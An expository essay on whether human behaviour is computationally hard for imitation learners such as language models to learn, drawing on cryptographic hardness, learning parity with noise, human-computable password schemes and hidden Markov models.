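# Is human behaviour computationally hard to learn?

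## What makes behaviour hard to learn

Imitation learning trains a system on records of what people did, so that it behaves as they would. The person or population in the records is the *demonstrator*, and the trained system is the *imitator*. A language model is an imitator in the first phase of its training, because it learns to predict each fragment of text from the fragments before it, and people wrote most of that text.

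More data and larger models generally produce better imitators. But since the 1980s theoretical computer scientists have had strong reasons to think that no learner can learn certain quite simple rules in a feasible running time, however many examples it receives. Nobody has settled whether human behaviour contains such rules. The question matters because the mathematical guarantees for ideal imitators assume unlimited computation, which no real imitator has.

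### Scoring an imitator

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) works with pairs (s, b). The situation s is what the imitator receives before predicting, such as a question, a chess position or the first half of a letter. The behaviour b is what the person then does. The records are a sample from a probability distribution over these pairs. For each situation, the imitator assigns a probability q(b | s) to every possible behaviour.

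The usual score is the *log loss*, log₂(1/q(b | s)), where b is what the person did. The loss is zero if the imitator gave b probability 1, one bit if it gave b probability 1/2, ten bits if 1/1024, and infinite if 0.

Take a woman who has tea with probability 3/4 and coffee with probability 1/4, independently each morning. An imitator that forecasts exactly those odds loses 0.415 bits on a tea morning and 2 bits on a coffee morning, which averages to 0.811. No forecast does better on average, and this floor is the *entropy* of her choice. A forecast of even odds costs 1 bit a morning. An overconfident forecast of 90% tea costs 0.94. In general, with p for the true probabilities,

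average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(b) log₂(p(b)/q(b)).

The first term is the entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the forecast matches the truth. Fortnow (2026) uses it in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* to measure how well a model fits its source. Here it is the imitator's *excess loss*, the number of bits per symbol by which its loss exceeds that of the best possible predictions from the same context. The excess loss is 0.19 bits for the even-odds forecast and 0.13 bits for the overconfident one.

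### Four causes of error

*True randomness* sets the floor. If the woman really chooses as a weighted coin would, 0.81 bits is the best that anyone can do.

*Missing information* also raises the floor on the imitator's loss, and the records alone can't distinguish it from randomness. Suppose she has coffee exactly when she slept badly, and the records don't include her sleep. Her choice isn't random, but the imitator still faces three-to-one odds and loses 0.81 bits a morning. A sleep diary would bring the loss to zero, while another ten years of the same records would not.

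*Too few samples* cause excess loss. Twenty mornings might happen to include twelve teas and eight coffees, and an imitator that uses those frequencies as its probabilities has a loss about 0.07 bits a morning above the floor. This excess shrinks as the records grow.

*Computational hardness* causes excess loss too, and here more records do not help. They already determine the rule behind the behaviour, but no learner with a feasible running time can extract it. (An imitator may also do badly because its designers built it badly. A better design at the same cost cures that, so it isn't a limit on imitation as such.)

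A thought experiment can separate computational hardness from other causes of poor prediction. It compares the best feasible learner with one that has the same data but unlimited computing time, so it can check every possible rule against the records and prefer the shortest one that fits. If the unlimited learner would predict no better, the difficulty comes from randomness, missing information or too few samples. If it would predict better, the difference is due to limited computation. Nobody can run the unlimited learner, however, and a poor score alone doesn't reveal its cause.

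### A pad and a key

Suppose a clerk encrypts messages, and an imitator has a record of every past message and its ciphertext. The imitator has to predict the ciphertext the clerk will write for a new message.

Suppose the clerk uses a one-time pad, a long table of random bits that he shares with the recipient. For every message bit b he takes a fresh pad bit c and writes b ⊕ c, flipping b if c is 1 and leaving it alone if c is 0. Since c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so is b ⊕ c, whatever b was. Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, point out that an eavesdropper gains nothing from seeing these bits, however much computing time he has. A learner can work out the used pad bits from the clerk's old records, but they don't help predict the next ones. Every predictor, even one with unlimited computing time, loses one bit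 for each bit the clerk writes, because it lacks the information in the unused part of the pad.

Suppose the clerk instead encrypts every dispatch with a cipher, in 128-bit blocks, using the same 128-bit key each time. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A wrong key has only about a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of reproducing a given block of his ciphertext, so two or three blocks (under fifty bytes) are enough to rule out every key but the true one. The records then determine his reply to any dispatch. A learner with unlimited computation can try all the keys, find the one that fits, and predict every later reply without loss. A machine that tests a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to do the same, and nobody knows a much faster method for a good cipher. A feasible imitator therefore keeps losing one bit per bit of ciphertext, as it did with the pad.

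Kearns and Valiant call the keyed problem "fair" because a small circuit containing the key generates all the clerk's work. With the pad, only a big random table generates it.

### One-way and pseudorandom functions

Ciphers of this kind depend on *one-way functions*. A function f is one-way if a fast algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but any fast algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives that output. "Fast" means the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the input, and "negligible" means the chance eventually drops below one over any polynomial in that length. Multiplication of two large primes is a familiar candidate, since the product is easy to compute but recovering the primes from it appears infeasible.

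A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits that no fast algorithm can distinguish from n truly random bits with more than negligible advantage. Equivalently, no fast algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Johan Håstad and colleagues showed in 1999 how to build such a generator from any one-way function.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect on log loss. The generator's output has only k bits of entropy, because the seed is its only source of randomness. Yet the best polynomial-time model still has a loss of nearly n bits, and it is barely longer than a program for coin flips, so it contains almost no learned structure. For example, with a 128-bit seed and a million bits of output, the entropy is 128 bits but the best feasible loss is about a million bits. Fortnow proves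 that any feasible model that predicts the generator's output at least as well as uniform guessing must itself be almost exactly uniform guessing. A well-trained imitator would therefore treat the whole output as noise, which is the right prediction given its limited compute.

Polynomial time is only a crude approximation of "feasible". Finzi and colleagues expect much finer differences to matter in machine learning, such as those between quadratic and higher-degree polynomial time, or between a network of fixed depth and one that can write out intermediate steps.

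A *pseudorandom function* extends the idea from one long string to a table of answers. A short key selects one function from an enormous family. Anyone with the key can quickly compute the answer to any input, but without it they cannot tell the answers from random ones, even after a great many examples. Oded Goldreich and colleagues constructed such functions in 1986, assuming that one-way functions exist.

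In an unrealistic version of the breakfast example, the woman feeds the date into a pseudorandom function with a secret 128-bit key and has coffee when the last two bits of the output are both 0. She has tea on about three mornings in four, and a feasible imitator can do no better than treat her choice as a weighted coin flip, with a loss of 0.81 bits. But the date and the key fully determine her choice. Each morning's choice reveals up to 0.81 bits of information about the key, so half a year of records contains roughly enough information to determine it, and after that all 0.81 bits are excess loss. No feasible imitator can distinguish these records from those produced by the coin or the bad nights.

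### Parity with noise

Cryptographers design ciphers to be hard to learn, but a much simpler problem, *learning parity with noise*, also appears to be hard. The learner has to find a secret string s of n bits from examples, each consisting of a random n-bit string x and a label. The correct label is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s at the places where s has a 1, and 0 if that number is even, but noise flips the label with some fixed probability below one half.

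If s is 1011, the strings 1100, 0110, 0011 and 1101 have the labels 1, 1, 0 and 0. Without noise, the learner can find s using school algebra modulo 2. Adding the first example to the last gives the string 0001 with label 1, so s ends in 1. Working backwards through the third, second and first examples gives the other three bits. If noise flips the label of 0011, the same algebra gives 0101, which is wrong in three of its four bits. The learner can't detect the mistake from these four examples, because their equations are still consistent.

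With four bits, the noise hardly matters, since a learner can test all 16 secrets on a few dozen examples and keep the one that gets the fewest labels wrong. At 128 bits and 10% noise, some 240 examples contain about enough information to identify the secret, but there are 2¹²⁸ secrets to try. Algebra doesn't avoid this search, because noise compounds when examples are added together. The sum of two labels is right 82% of the time, the sum of ten 55%, and the sum of fifty 50.0007%. *On the Hardness of PAC-learning Stabilizer States with Noise* (2021) describes the change from the noiseless problem to the noisy one as a "striking phase transition".

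Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, found a method that keeps the sums short and reduces both the running time and the number of examples to 2^O(n/log n), which is only just below exponential. *The Learning Stabilizers with Noise problem* (2024) reports that more than 25 years of study have produced no fundamentally faster algorithm, classical or quantum. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) gives a typical modern statement of the hardness assumption, that no randomized polynomial-time algorithm recovers a uniformly random secret with constant probability once n is large.

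The formal evidence for the assumption is weaker than its track record. *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) cites an exponential lower bound for learners that use only statistics of the examples, but the method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman isn't restricted in that way and runs faster than the bound. The same paper lists stronger and weaker versions of the assumption. Under the strongest, the best possible running time is 2^(n/log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent, while the weakest requires only that the running time exceed every polynomial by a modest margin.

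### Simple rules that are hard to learn

Goldreich's construction already implied that some small circuits are unlearnable if one-way functions exist. Kearns and Valiant asked how simple a rule could be and still be hard to learn, and they approached the question by treating an eavesdropper as a learning algorithm.

In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only she can invert, using a secret called the trapdoor. An eavesdropper, Eve, can therefore generate as many examples of the inverse function as she wants by picking values of x, computing f(x), and recording the pairs (f(x), x). If she could learn the inverse from these examples, she could decrypt messages sent to Alice.

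In the RSA version of the argument, Alice publishes N, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e, and the encryption of x is xᵉ mod N. Each training example contains the encrypted number, a list of that number's repeated squares, N and e, and its label is the last bit of x. If a fast learner produced a hypothesis that guessed this bit even slightly better than chance, an earlier theorem would give a way to use it to recover all of x, which would break RSA. Computing the label with the trapdoor takes very little work, because the repeated squares already supply most of the computation needed for decryption.

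Because of that shallowness, the result applies even to simple rules. Kearns and Valiant show that a polynomial-time learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata, or constant-depth threshold circuits (a simplified kind of neural network) would break RSA and factor a class of large integers that number theorists believe are intractable to factor. This holds however the learner expresses its hypothesis, provided that a fast algorithm can evaluate it.

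These results all depend on unproven assumptions, such as that RSA is secure, that factoring is hard, or that one-way functions exist. Blum, Furst and colleagues note in *Cryptographic Primitives Based on Hard Learning Problems* that, on present knowledge, even a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish them. They also prove a result in the opposite direction, building a pseudorandom generator from any class of functions that is hard to predict on average. Anyone who doubts that such learning problems exist must also doubt modern cryptography. But someone could accept that they exist and still deny that they occur in human behaviour.

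### Hard for the onlooker, easy for the person

Only the learner faces this difficulty. The clerk does his job quickly because he has the key. A short, fast program containing the key would imitate him perfectly, and somebody could write it today if he told them the key. But finding that program from his records is infeasible. Fortnow makes the same point about AES, a standard cipher: an efficient model exists, but a training procedure that found it would have broken the cipher.

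He also gives an example in which no efficient model even exists. Someone picks a random x, computes f(x) for a one-way f, and writes down f(x) followed by x. This is easy to write because the writer starts with x. A predictor that reads from left to right sees f(x) first and has to invert f to predict x, so no feasible predictor does well, however it was obtained. The unlimited learner handles both cases. A single leaked line could give an imitator a missing key, but nothing comparable would help with the one-way function.

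### Worst cases and typical cases

In Kearns and Valiant's learning model, a learner must succeed on every rule in a class and under every distribution of examples, so "hard" means only that each fast learner fails on some rule under some distribution. Blum and colleagues give the exaggerated example of a learner that succeeds on every formula with an even number of variables and on all but a few scattered formulae with an odd number. This learner fails by the model's definition, even though it would work well for most purposes. *Average-case hardness* is the stronger claim that learners fail on typical instances from a stated distribution.

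For parity with noise, the hardest secrets are barely harder to learn than typical ones. Blum and colleagues show that a learner can turn any secret into a random one by picking a random parity function and adding its value to every label. The learner then solves the new problem and subtracts the function it added to recover the original secret. A method that works on typical secrets therefore works on all of them, a guarantee that few problems have.

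The behaviour of a particular population is a single distribution, which may be easy to learn even if a class that includes it is hard to learn. Guerzhoy makes this objection to a claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable. He notes that satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, is NP-complete, yet instances with two terms per clause are easy. Showing that human behaviour is hard to learn requires finding hard-to-learn rules in what people actually do, and these must occur often enough to affect the average loss. The obvious place to look for such rules is in people's use of ciphers.

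## The case for hardness from ciphers and mental computation

The clerk with the 128-bit cipher does a job that no feasible imitator could take over, but he needs a machine for it, or a great deal of paper. The argument for hardness is stronger if it also works for someone with only a memory and some mental arithmetic, because then nobody can reply that the hard part belongs to the machine. It runs as follows:

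1. People can memorise a random key.
2. They can use the key to compute a function in their heads.
3. For some such functions, no feasible learner can predict the answers to new inputs from a record of old inputs and answers.

If all this is true, some of the behaviour that people are capable of is computationally hard to learn.

People can memorise keys. Blum and Vempala (2020), in *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model*, mention Akira Haraguchi, who learned 100,000 digits of π in 10 to 15 years. They estimate that anyone can memorise a random digit for each letter of the alphabet with half an hour of concentrated effort and about as much rehearsal later. Those 26 digits make an 86-bit key.

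However, a function simple enough to compute in one's head is often simple enough for a learner to work out. Two login schemes presented at a security conference in 2006 relied only on the user's cognitive skills and a secret set of pictures. Golle and Wagner's *Cryptanalysis of a Cognitive Authentication Scheme* attacked them with a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. The solver recovered a user's key in a few seconds from a small number of logins.

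### A keyed function for the head

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, propose a function that they think would survive such attacks. The user memorises a secret map from n images to random digits. To log in, he looks at a challenge, which is a row of 14 of these images in places numbered 0 to 13. The challenge is public, and only the map is secret. If x₀ to x₁₃ are the secret digits of the images in those places, the right answer is

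x_j + x₁₂ + x₁₃ mod 10, where j = x₁₀ + x₁₁ mod 10.

("Mod 10" means that he keeps only the last digit of the sum.)

In their example, place 10 shows lightning, whose secret digit is 9, and place 11 shows a dog, whose digit is 3. These add up to 12, so j is 2. The user looks at place 2 and finds some minions, whose digit is 7. Place 12 holds a man standing on the world (4) and place 13 a kangaroo (5). Since 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, he types 6. The other nine images in places 0 to 9 play no part, but an observer who doesn't know the digits for lightning and the dog can't tell which nine those are. (An observer who also heard the user think aloud would have the map in no time.)

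The user answers ten challenges to produce a ten-digit password. Each answer takes nine elementary steps: recalling five digits, doing three additions and making one look-up. The user never has to hold more than three things in mind at once.

Jeremiah Blocki, the main author, memorised a map for 100 images in about two hours, and with practice he answered challenges in 7.5 seconds on average. Results from one motivated cryptographer are weak evidence about people in general, but the argument is only that some person can do this.

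### Why the map is hard to recover

If an observer knew j, each answer would give him a linear equation in three unknown digits, and he could work out the whole map from a hundred or so of these equations with school algebra. Without knowing j, he can guess that it is 0, which is right one time in ten. When the guess is wrong, the equation still holds by chance one time in ten. So x₀ + x₁₂ + x₁₃ matches the answer 19% of the time, whereas three unrelated digits would match it 10% of the time. The problem is therefore related to parity with noise, but with digits instead of bits, three unknowns in each equation and very heavy noise.

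Because there are three unknowns, someone who knows any two of the 14 digits still can't predict the answer better than chance. A learner that looks for correlations between the answer and single images or pairs of images will therefore find none.

Blocki and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound for *statistical algorithms*, which extract a limited summary from each fresh example and never combine the examples exactly. Most standard methods have a version of this kind, including local search, principal component analysis and gradient methods for convex problems. Any statistical algorithm needs about n^1.5 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to find a map that agrees with the secret one noticeably better than chance.

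Gaussian elimination, the school algebra of the last section, combines examples exactly and so escapes the bound. The rest of the case therefore depends on a conjecture. Each challenge and its answer can be treated as a constraint on the unknown digits, in a puzzle whose solution was planted in advance. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximately recover the planted map from n^s or fewer random examples. Here the exponent s is 3/2, the smaller of two numbers. The first is half the number of digits an attacker must fix to bias the answer, which gives 3/2. The second is one more than the number he must fix to make the function linear, less an arbitrarily small margin, which gives about 3 because fixing x₁₀ and x₁₁ is enough.

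An imitator, however, only has to predict answers, not write down the map. Blocki and colleagues prove that prediction is no easier here, although in learning theory it can be much easier. The answer is the sum of x₁₃ and something that depends only on the other 13 images. If those 13 are kept fixed while the last image is varied, the differences between the imitator's correct predictions equal the differences between the secret digits. An imitator that was right noticeably more than 10% of the time would therefore reveal an approximate map, which is infeasible with too few examples if the conjecture holds. A feasible imitator with too few examples can then only guess uniformly, at a loss of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits per answer. Once the records determine the map, all of that loss is excess loss.

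They also tried to break the scheme by brute-force search, giving a general-purpose constraint solver up to 2.5 days per attempt on a four-core desktop computer. With 30 images, the solver found the map from 300 examples in 2 hours 20 minutes but failed with 100 examples. With 50 images, it took 7 hours with 10,000 examples and failed with 1,000. With 100 images, it failed even with 10,000. More examples made the search faster. For 26 images, the time fell from 23.5 hours with 50 examples to two minutes with 10,000.

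They also published 18 instances as public challenges, with a prize of $20 for each. By September 2016, their own solver had broken one, with 30 images and 300 examples, and the other 17 remained unbroken. Nobody seems to have reported a break since, but this is weak evidence of hardness because the prizes total only $360. The solver's failures are also weak evidence, because a general-purpose program is unlikely to find the best attack, and a better attack than the solver's exists.

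### How long an observer has to watch

A map for 100 images contains 332 bits, and each answer can reveal at most 3.32 of them. Even a learner with unlimited computing power therefore needs at least 100 answers to be sure of the map, though it wouldn't need many more. Blocki would take 12.5 minutes to give 100 answers.

A feasible learner can use Gaussian elimination if it sees enough answers. It picks two images, guesses their digits, and keeps only the challenges with those images in places 10 and 11. It then knows j for each of these challenges, so each answer gives a linear equation. Only about one challenge in n² qualifies, and the attack needs about n equations, so it takes on the order of n³ answers. For 100 images that is a million answers, which a person would need 87 days without sleep to give.

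But Blocki and colleagues point out in an appendix that an attacker who does more computation can manage with fewer observed answers. If he guesses the digits of ten images instead of two, there are 10¹⁰ possible guesses, but about one challenge in 110 now has known digits in both places, so 10,000 answers yield about 91 equations for the remaining 90 digits. Checking each guess takes up to a million operations, for a total of about 10¹⁶. At the laptop speed that Blum and Vempala assume elsewhere, 10¹¹ operations a second, the attack would take a little more than a day. With only 1,000 answers it fails, because he would have to guess about 27 digits.

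| Answers seen | Time at 7.5 seconds each | What is known for a map of 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 minutes | The fewest that could determine the map |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | Equals n^1.5, the rough limit of what the conjecture covers |
| 10,000 | 21 hours | Defeated the solver, but enough for an attacker who guesses ten digits first |
| 1,000,000 | 87 days | Enough for plain Gaussian elimination |

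The second row is the least certain. The conjecture describes what happens as n grows, and the paper lists exact security at particular sizes as an open question. It also sketches a statistical algorithm that succeeds with n^1.5 examples times some logarithmic factors, so for large n the number of examples needed is close to the lower bound.

The gap between the feasible learner and the unlimited one is therefore polynomial. Both need a number of examples that grows as a modest power of n, and anyone who watches for long enough will learn the map. This is much weaker hardness than that of a good cipher, for which another million records would not help a feasible learner. For Blocki's 100 images, the behaviour is plausibly hard to learn after watching for a quarter of an hour and almost certainly learnable after a day or two.

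A person can widen the gap by working harder, because the scheme has versions in which the user adds up more digits to find j and to get the answer. If five digits go into j and eleven more into the final sum, s rises to 6 and the number of steps rises from 9 to 33. At Blocki's pace, each answer then takes 27.5 seconds. A statistical attacker would need about 10¹² answers, which would take about 870,000 years to produce. The attacker who first guesses ten digits would need only about 27 million, but those would still take about 23 years of non-stop mental arithmetic. So although an attacker would succeed with enough answers, a polynomial gap can require more of them than any real person could give in a lifetime.

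In ordinary use, the observer would see far less than these rates suggest. Each account has its own fixed challenges, so a user who logs in twice gives the same answers twice. Somebody with 25 accounts and ten-digit passwords would reveal answers to only 250 challenges. An imitator who copied the old passwords could log in to all 25 accounts and would fail only on a new one.

### Counting the steps

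Blum and Vempala doubt that "polynomial" and "exponential" are useful terms for mental computation. People can only handle short inputs, perhaps 25 symbols, and in that range the exponential 10^(x/10) is smaller than the linear 10(x + 10). They count steps instead. In their model, a person has a long-term memory that is slow to write to but quick to read, and a short-term memory that holds two or three items. Reading or writing an item takes about one step. The adversary has a computer that can run 10²⁴ steps, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer of 2018 about eight weeks.

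The simplest scheme they analyse turns a website's name into a password by replacing each letter with a memorised digit, which takes three steps per letter. The scheme isn't computationally hard to learn, because an observer lacks only the digits he hasn't yet seen and has nothing to compute once he has seen them. For the 500 most popular web domains, he has the digits he needs for the next password after seeing six or seven passwords.

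A more elaborate scheme, named after the song *Skip to My Lou*, takes 5n + 3 steps for n letters. The user starts with the digit of the last letter, then goes through the word from the beginning, adding each letter's digit to the total mod 10 and writing down the total only when it is less than 5. If A is 1, B is 2 and so on, mod 10, the letters of GMAIL are 7, 3, 1, 9, 2. The total starts at 2 and becomes 9, 2, 3, 2, 4, so the user writes 2324. An observer can't tell where the missing total belongs.

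They use this to propose a one-way function that a person can compute mentally. The text is now fixed and public, about 85 letters long for a 26-letter alphabet, and the input is the secret letter map. At their usual rate of a third of a second to a second per step, a person would take two and a half to seven minutes to compute it. Their only evidence that the function is hard to invert is that they know of no way to recover the map from the output in fewer than 10²⁴ steps.

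Blum and Vempala's candidates for a pseudorandom generator have even less support. They write that they have "only a hope" that the output looks random, and they prove that an attacker can break one version with ten-digit seeds in at most 10¹⁶ operations. Another version prints its seed at the start of the output, and its key is only ten digits long, so an attacker could try all ten billion keys. The model is most useful for measuring what people can compute. The work on image maps has made much more progress on whether the results are hard to learn.

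### When the person supplies the noise

In 2001, Nicholas Hopper and Manuel Blum had designed a login protocol directly around parity with noise, so that its security would rest on a problem that many people had already failed to solve. As Blocki and colleagues describe it, the user memorises a few secret positions in a row of n digits. The computer shows him n random digits, and he replies with the sum, mod 10, of the digits at his positions. Occasionally he gives a random digit instead, because otherwise an eavesdropper could find the positions by Gaussian elimination.

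The secret has to be fairly large. Choosing ten positions out of 100 gives 1.7 × 10¹³ possible secrets, but an attacker can split the search into two halves of five positions each, which reduces the work to around 10¹⁰ steps. More positions would stop the attacker, but the user would have longer sums to do.

A worse problem is that people are bad at producing random numbers on purpose. The hardness of parity with noise depends on the noise having no pattern, and Blocki and colleagues suggest that the problem might become easy when a person supplies the noise. If people have habits when they try to be random, an imitator can learn them. Hopper and Blum also devised a version without noise, in which the user memorises pairs of positions and adds up the smaller digit from each pair. But a row of 100 digits has 4,950 possible pairs, and an attacker can treat each pair as a separate unknown and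 solve for them all with about 4,950 equations.

So the protocol with the best-studied hardness assumption requires users to do something that people do badly. The image map avoids this because its answers are deterministic, but it relies on a newer, less tested conjecture.

### Pencils, playing cards and computers

People have long used stronger keyed functions than these with a little equipment. In 1953 a Brooklyn newspaper boy found a hollow nickel containing a tiny photograph of columns of digits, which was a message to the Soviet agent Reino Häyhänen. It was in a cipher now known as VIC, which an agent works with pencil and paper from a few memorised items, including a date and a line from a song. American analysts couldn't read the message until Häyhänen defected in 1957 and explained the system. This shows that a trained person can memorise a strong cipher, but it is weak evidence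 that the cipher is hard to learn from examples. The analysts had one message and didn't know the method, whereas an imitator would have many messages together with their encryptions.

Bruce Schneier's Solitaire cipher, published in 1999, uses a deck of cards. The key is the order of the 54 cards, jokers included, which is 237 bits if the order is random. The user moves the jokers, cuts the deck, reads off a number, adds it to the next letter of the message, and repeats this for every letter. Paul Crowley soon found that two successive numbers agree about once in 22.5 times, when they should agree once in 26.

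Cryptographers consider that a serious defect, because an ideal cipher has no detectable pattern. But it would be of almost no use to an imitator, since a predictor that knew the previous number and fully exploited the bias would save only about 0.0007 bits per letter, out of 4.7. Many ciphers are considered broken because of measurable departures from randomness that are too small to help an imitator predict what comes next.

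A computer can do all of the computation for a person. Millions of people use modern ciphers every day without knowing it, and some of the output appears in public text. Developers publish hashes (short fingerprints computed by a public function) of their files, and some people post encrypted messages.

Hashes and encrypted text pose different problems for an imitator. A hash has no secret key, so an imitator that can see the file can compute its hash, given enough steps. If the hash comes before the text, predicting the text means inverting a one-way function. Encrypted text does have a secret key, and the message is usually ordinary language, which a good predictor can predict with a loss of about one bit per letter. An unlimited learner would find the key and reach that loss, while a feasible imitator would stay at the full eight bits per byte. More observation doesn't close this gap,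 although it does for mental arithmetic.

Whether a computer's output counts as human behaviour makes little difference to the argument in principle, because people can do the mental schemes without a computer. It doesn't affect a language model's score either, because the model has to predict the encrypted text in the record along with everything else.

### Possible behaviour and common behaviour

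Hardly anybody does these things, but one demonstrator with a memorised map is enough for the argument's conclusion that some *possible* human behaviour is hard to learn. If the argument is sound, nobody can guarantee that a feasible imitator will match every human being as soon as the records determine what that person does. But an imitator's average performance depends on what people commonly do, and a single cryptographer has no noticeable effect on that.

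The one study of ordinary users, *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords* (Samadi, Vempala and Kalai, 2018), suggests that such behaviour would remain rare even if somebody promoted it. Its participants were 66 online workers, each paid to learn one of two schemes that replace the letters of a website's name with other letters. Both schemes are far simpler than the image map, and an observer can work them out after seeing a handful of passwords. Participants learned to produce an eight-character password in 19 or 25 seconds, depending on the scheme. After a month, about 60% had dropped out, and most of those who remained still pressed a button that reminded them of their key. Only nine people completed the final session without the reminder. Samadi and colleagues reasonably call these results a lower bound on usability, since people had other reasons to leave and were not penalised for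 pressing the button.

The hardness results also require a random key and challenges drawn at random from an enormous set, conditions that people don't create by themselves. People who choose their own keys may choose predictable ones. Samadi and colleagues suggest that people might pair the letter *a* with *p* more often than with other letters, as in "apple", and that someone called Alice might be more likely to pick *l*. In Blocki's scheme, a computer generates both the map and the challenges, and the user only memorises the map and responds to the challenges. Since this behaviour was designed to be hard to predict, it provides little evidence about whether ordinary behaviour is hard to predict.

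If one symbol in a million of everything people write were an answer from a scheme like Blocki's, the excess loss of 3.32 bits on each would raise an imitator's average loss over all text by 0.0000033 bits per symbol. Encrypted text is more common, but even if it made up one character in 10,000, it would add less than a thousandth of a bit to the average.

A defender of the argument can answer that averages are the wrong measure when somebody relies on the rare case. A login scheme, for example, is meant to pose a challenge that the real user can answer and an impostor can't, however well the impostor imitates the rest of the user's conversation. This is a fair point about passwords, but it doesn't show that ordinary talk, work and correspondence are hard to learn. For that, the hidden key would have to be something people have without any training, such as a fact they are keeping to themselves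 or a decision they haven't yet announced.

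## The case for hardness from secrets and unobserved state

Everybody has secrets of this sort. A house buyer knows the most she will pay, and a crime novelist knows by the second chapter who committed the crime. A person's *private state* is what they remember or have decided but haven't shown. It can affect what they say long before they reveal it, if they ever do.

Private state is often just missing information. If a man thinks of a number from 1 to 16 and gives no clue to it, more computation won't help a learner guess it. Private state creates a computational problem only if the visible record contains information that narrows down the secret, but no feasible learner can use that information.

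If he tells nobody, and nothing he does depends on the number until he bets on that horse next spring, the record contains no trace of it. An imitator can only give each horse a probability of 1/16, so it loses 4 bits when he places the bet. A learner with unlimited computation loses the same 4 bits, so there is no excess loss. A secret that leaves no trace can't be computationally hard to learn, however large it is.

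But he might leak information about the number by answering a friend's questions, or he might commit to it by writing down something he has calculated from it, then reveal it later. In either case, the record contains evidence about the secret before the imitator has to predict something that depends on it, and using that evidence takes computation.

A secret is hard to infer only if it has too many possible values to list and the evidence depends on several of its parts at once. If the secret is one of 16 numbers, an imitator needs hardly any computation to go through the list and cross out the ones that don't fit. The host of a game of Twenty Questions who picks one of 50,000 words has a secret of 15.6 bits, and a computer can recheck all 50,000 after every answer. Even a large secret is easy to infer if each piece of evidence reflects only one part of it. Someone with 40 independent yes-or-no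 opinions could be in any of about a trillion states, but if each remark reflects only one opinion, an imitator can keep 40 separate tallies.

### Secrets that leak slowly

The standard mathematical model of slow leakage is the *hidden Markov model*. At each step, it moves at random to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and then produces a symbol with probabilities that depend on the new state. An observer sees only the symbols.

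Behaviour that depends on a hidden state can still take little computation to predict. Suppose a shop assistant is equally likely to start the day tired or rested. He gives curt answers 80% of the time when tired and 20% when rested, and there is a 10% chance that his condition changes between one customer and the next. If his first answer is curt, the probability that he is tired rises to 80%. By the next customer it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, so the chance of another curt answer is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2, or about 64%. An imitator that knows these probabilities can repeat the calculation for each customer, and the work per customer grows only as the square of the number of hidden states.

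Learning the probabilities in a hidden Markov model can be computationally hard. Michael Kearns and colleagues showed in 1994 that a fast algorithm for learning a closely related class of models would also solve parity with noise, the problem of finding a secret string from the noisy labels of random strings. Elchanan Mossel and Sébastien Roch showed the same for hidden Markov models in 2005.

The construction builds the parity problem into the model. Suppose the secret string is 1011, which has 1s in the first, third and fourth places. The model produces four random bits, one at a time. Its hidden state records how many bits it has produced and whether the number of 1s so far in those three places is even or odd. If the bits are 1101, the count is odd after each of the first three bits and even after the fourth. The fifth symbol is 0 for even and 1 for odd, except that noise flips it 10%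 of the time. The model then starts again with four new bits.

Each round reveals a little of the secret string. With a 128-bit string, the model has only a few hundred hidden states, and about 240 rounds contain enough information to determine the string. But a learner that could predict the results noticeably better than chance could also recover the string, and nobody knows how to do that in feasible time.

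The human equivalent would be an official who hears 128 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and, apart from occasional mistakes, says yes when an odd number of certain facts are true. It is hard to think of anyone who decides like this. If his verdict depended on just three of the facts, a learner could test all 341,376 possible trios against the records. If each relevant fact made a yes somewhat more likely on its own, the learner could find the facts one at a time. Most ordinary hints seem to be informative on their own in this way, as when a tired man is curter or a buyer with more money haggles less.

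Mossel and Roch also proved that hidden Markov models can be learned in polynomial time if their transition matrices are *nonsingular*, which roughly means that no step wipes out information about the previous hidden state. The shop assistant meets this condition, because a man who was tired for the last customer is probably still tired. The parity model doesn't, because whenever a random bit arrives at a marked place, anyone who doesn't see that bit loses all knowledge of whether the count is even or odd. So unobserved state alone isn't enough to make learning hard, and the known hard cases also have steps that wipe out information about the previous state.

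### Predicting from a short window

Even where long-range structure is hard to learn, a predictor that ignores it may do only slightly worse on average. Vatsal Sharan, Sham Kakade, Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant proved a general bound in 2018. If a sequence's past and future share at most I bits of information, a predictor that uses only the last ℓ symbols can have an average loss at most about I/ℓ bits per symbol higher than that of an ideal predictor that has the entire past and knows the true distribution.

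A listener who joins a conversation halfway through shows why. The part he missed shares at most I bits of information with everything that follows, so knowing it could improve his predictions by at most I bits in total. Over the next ℓ symbols, that is at most I/ℓ bits per symbol on average, so what he missed becomes less useful the longer he listens.

In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current hidden state, so the mutual information I between past and future is at most the logarithm of the number of states. For the 128-bit parity model, this bound is about nine bits, so predicting from the last 900 symbols is enough to keep the average excess loss to at most 0.01 bits.

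In this example, a predictor that ignores the window does even better. Only one symbol in 129 is predictable, and knowing the secret string would save 0.53 bits on it. A predictor that treats every symbol as a coin flip therefore has an excess loss of only 0.004 bits per symbol, averaged over everything the official says. Yet it predicts his verdicts no better than chance.

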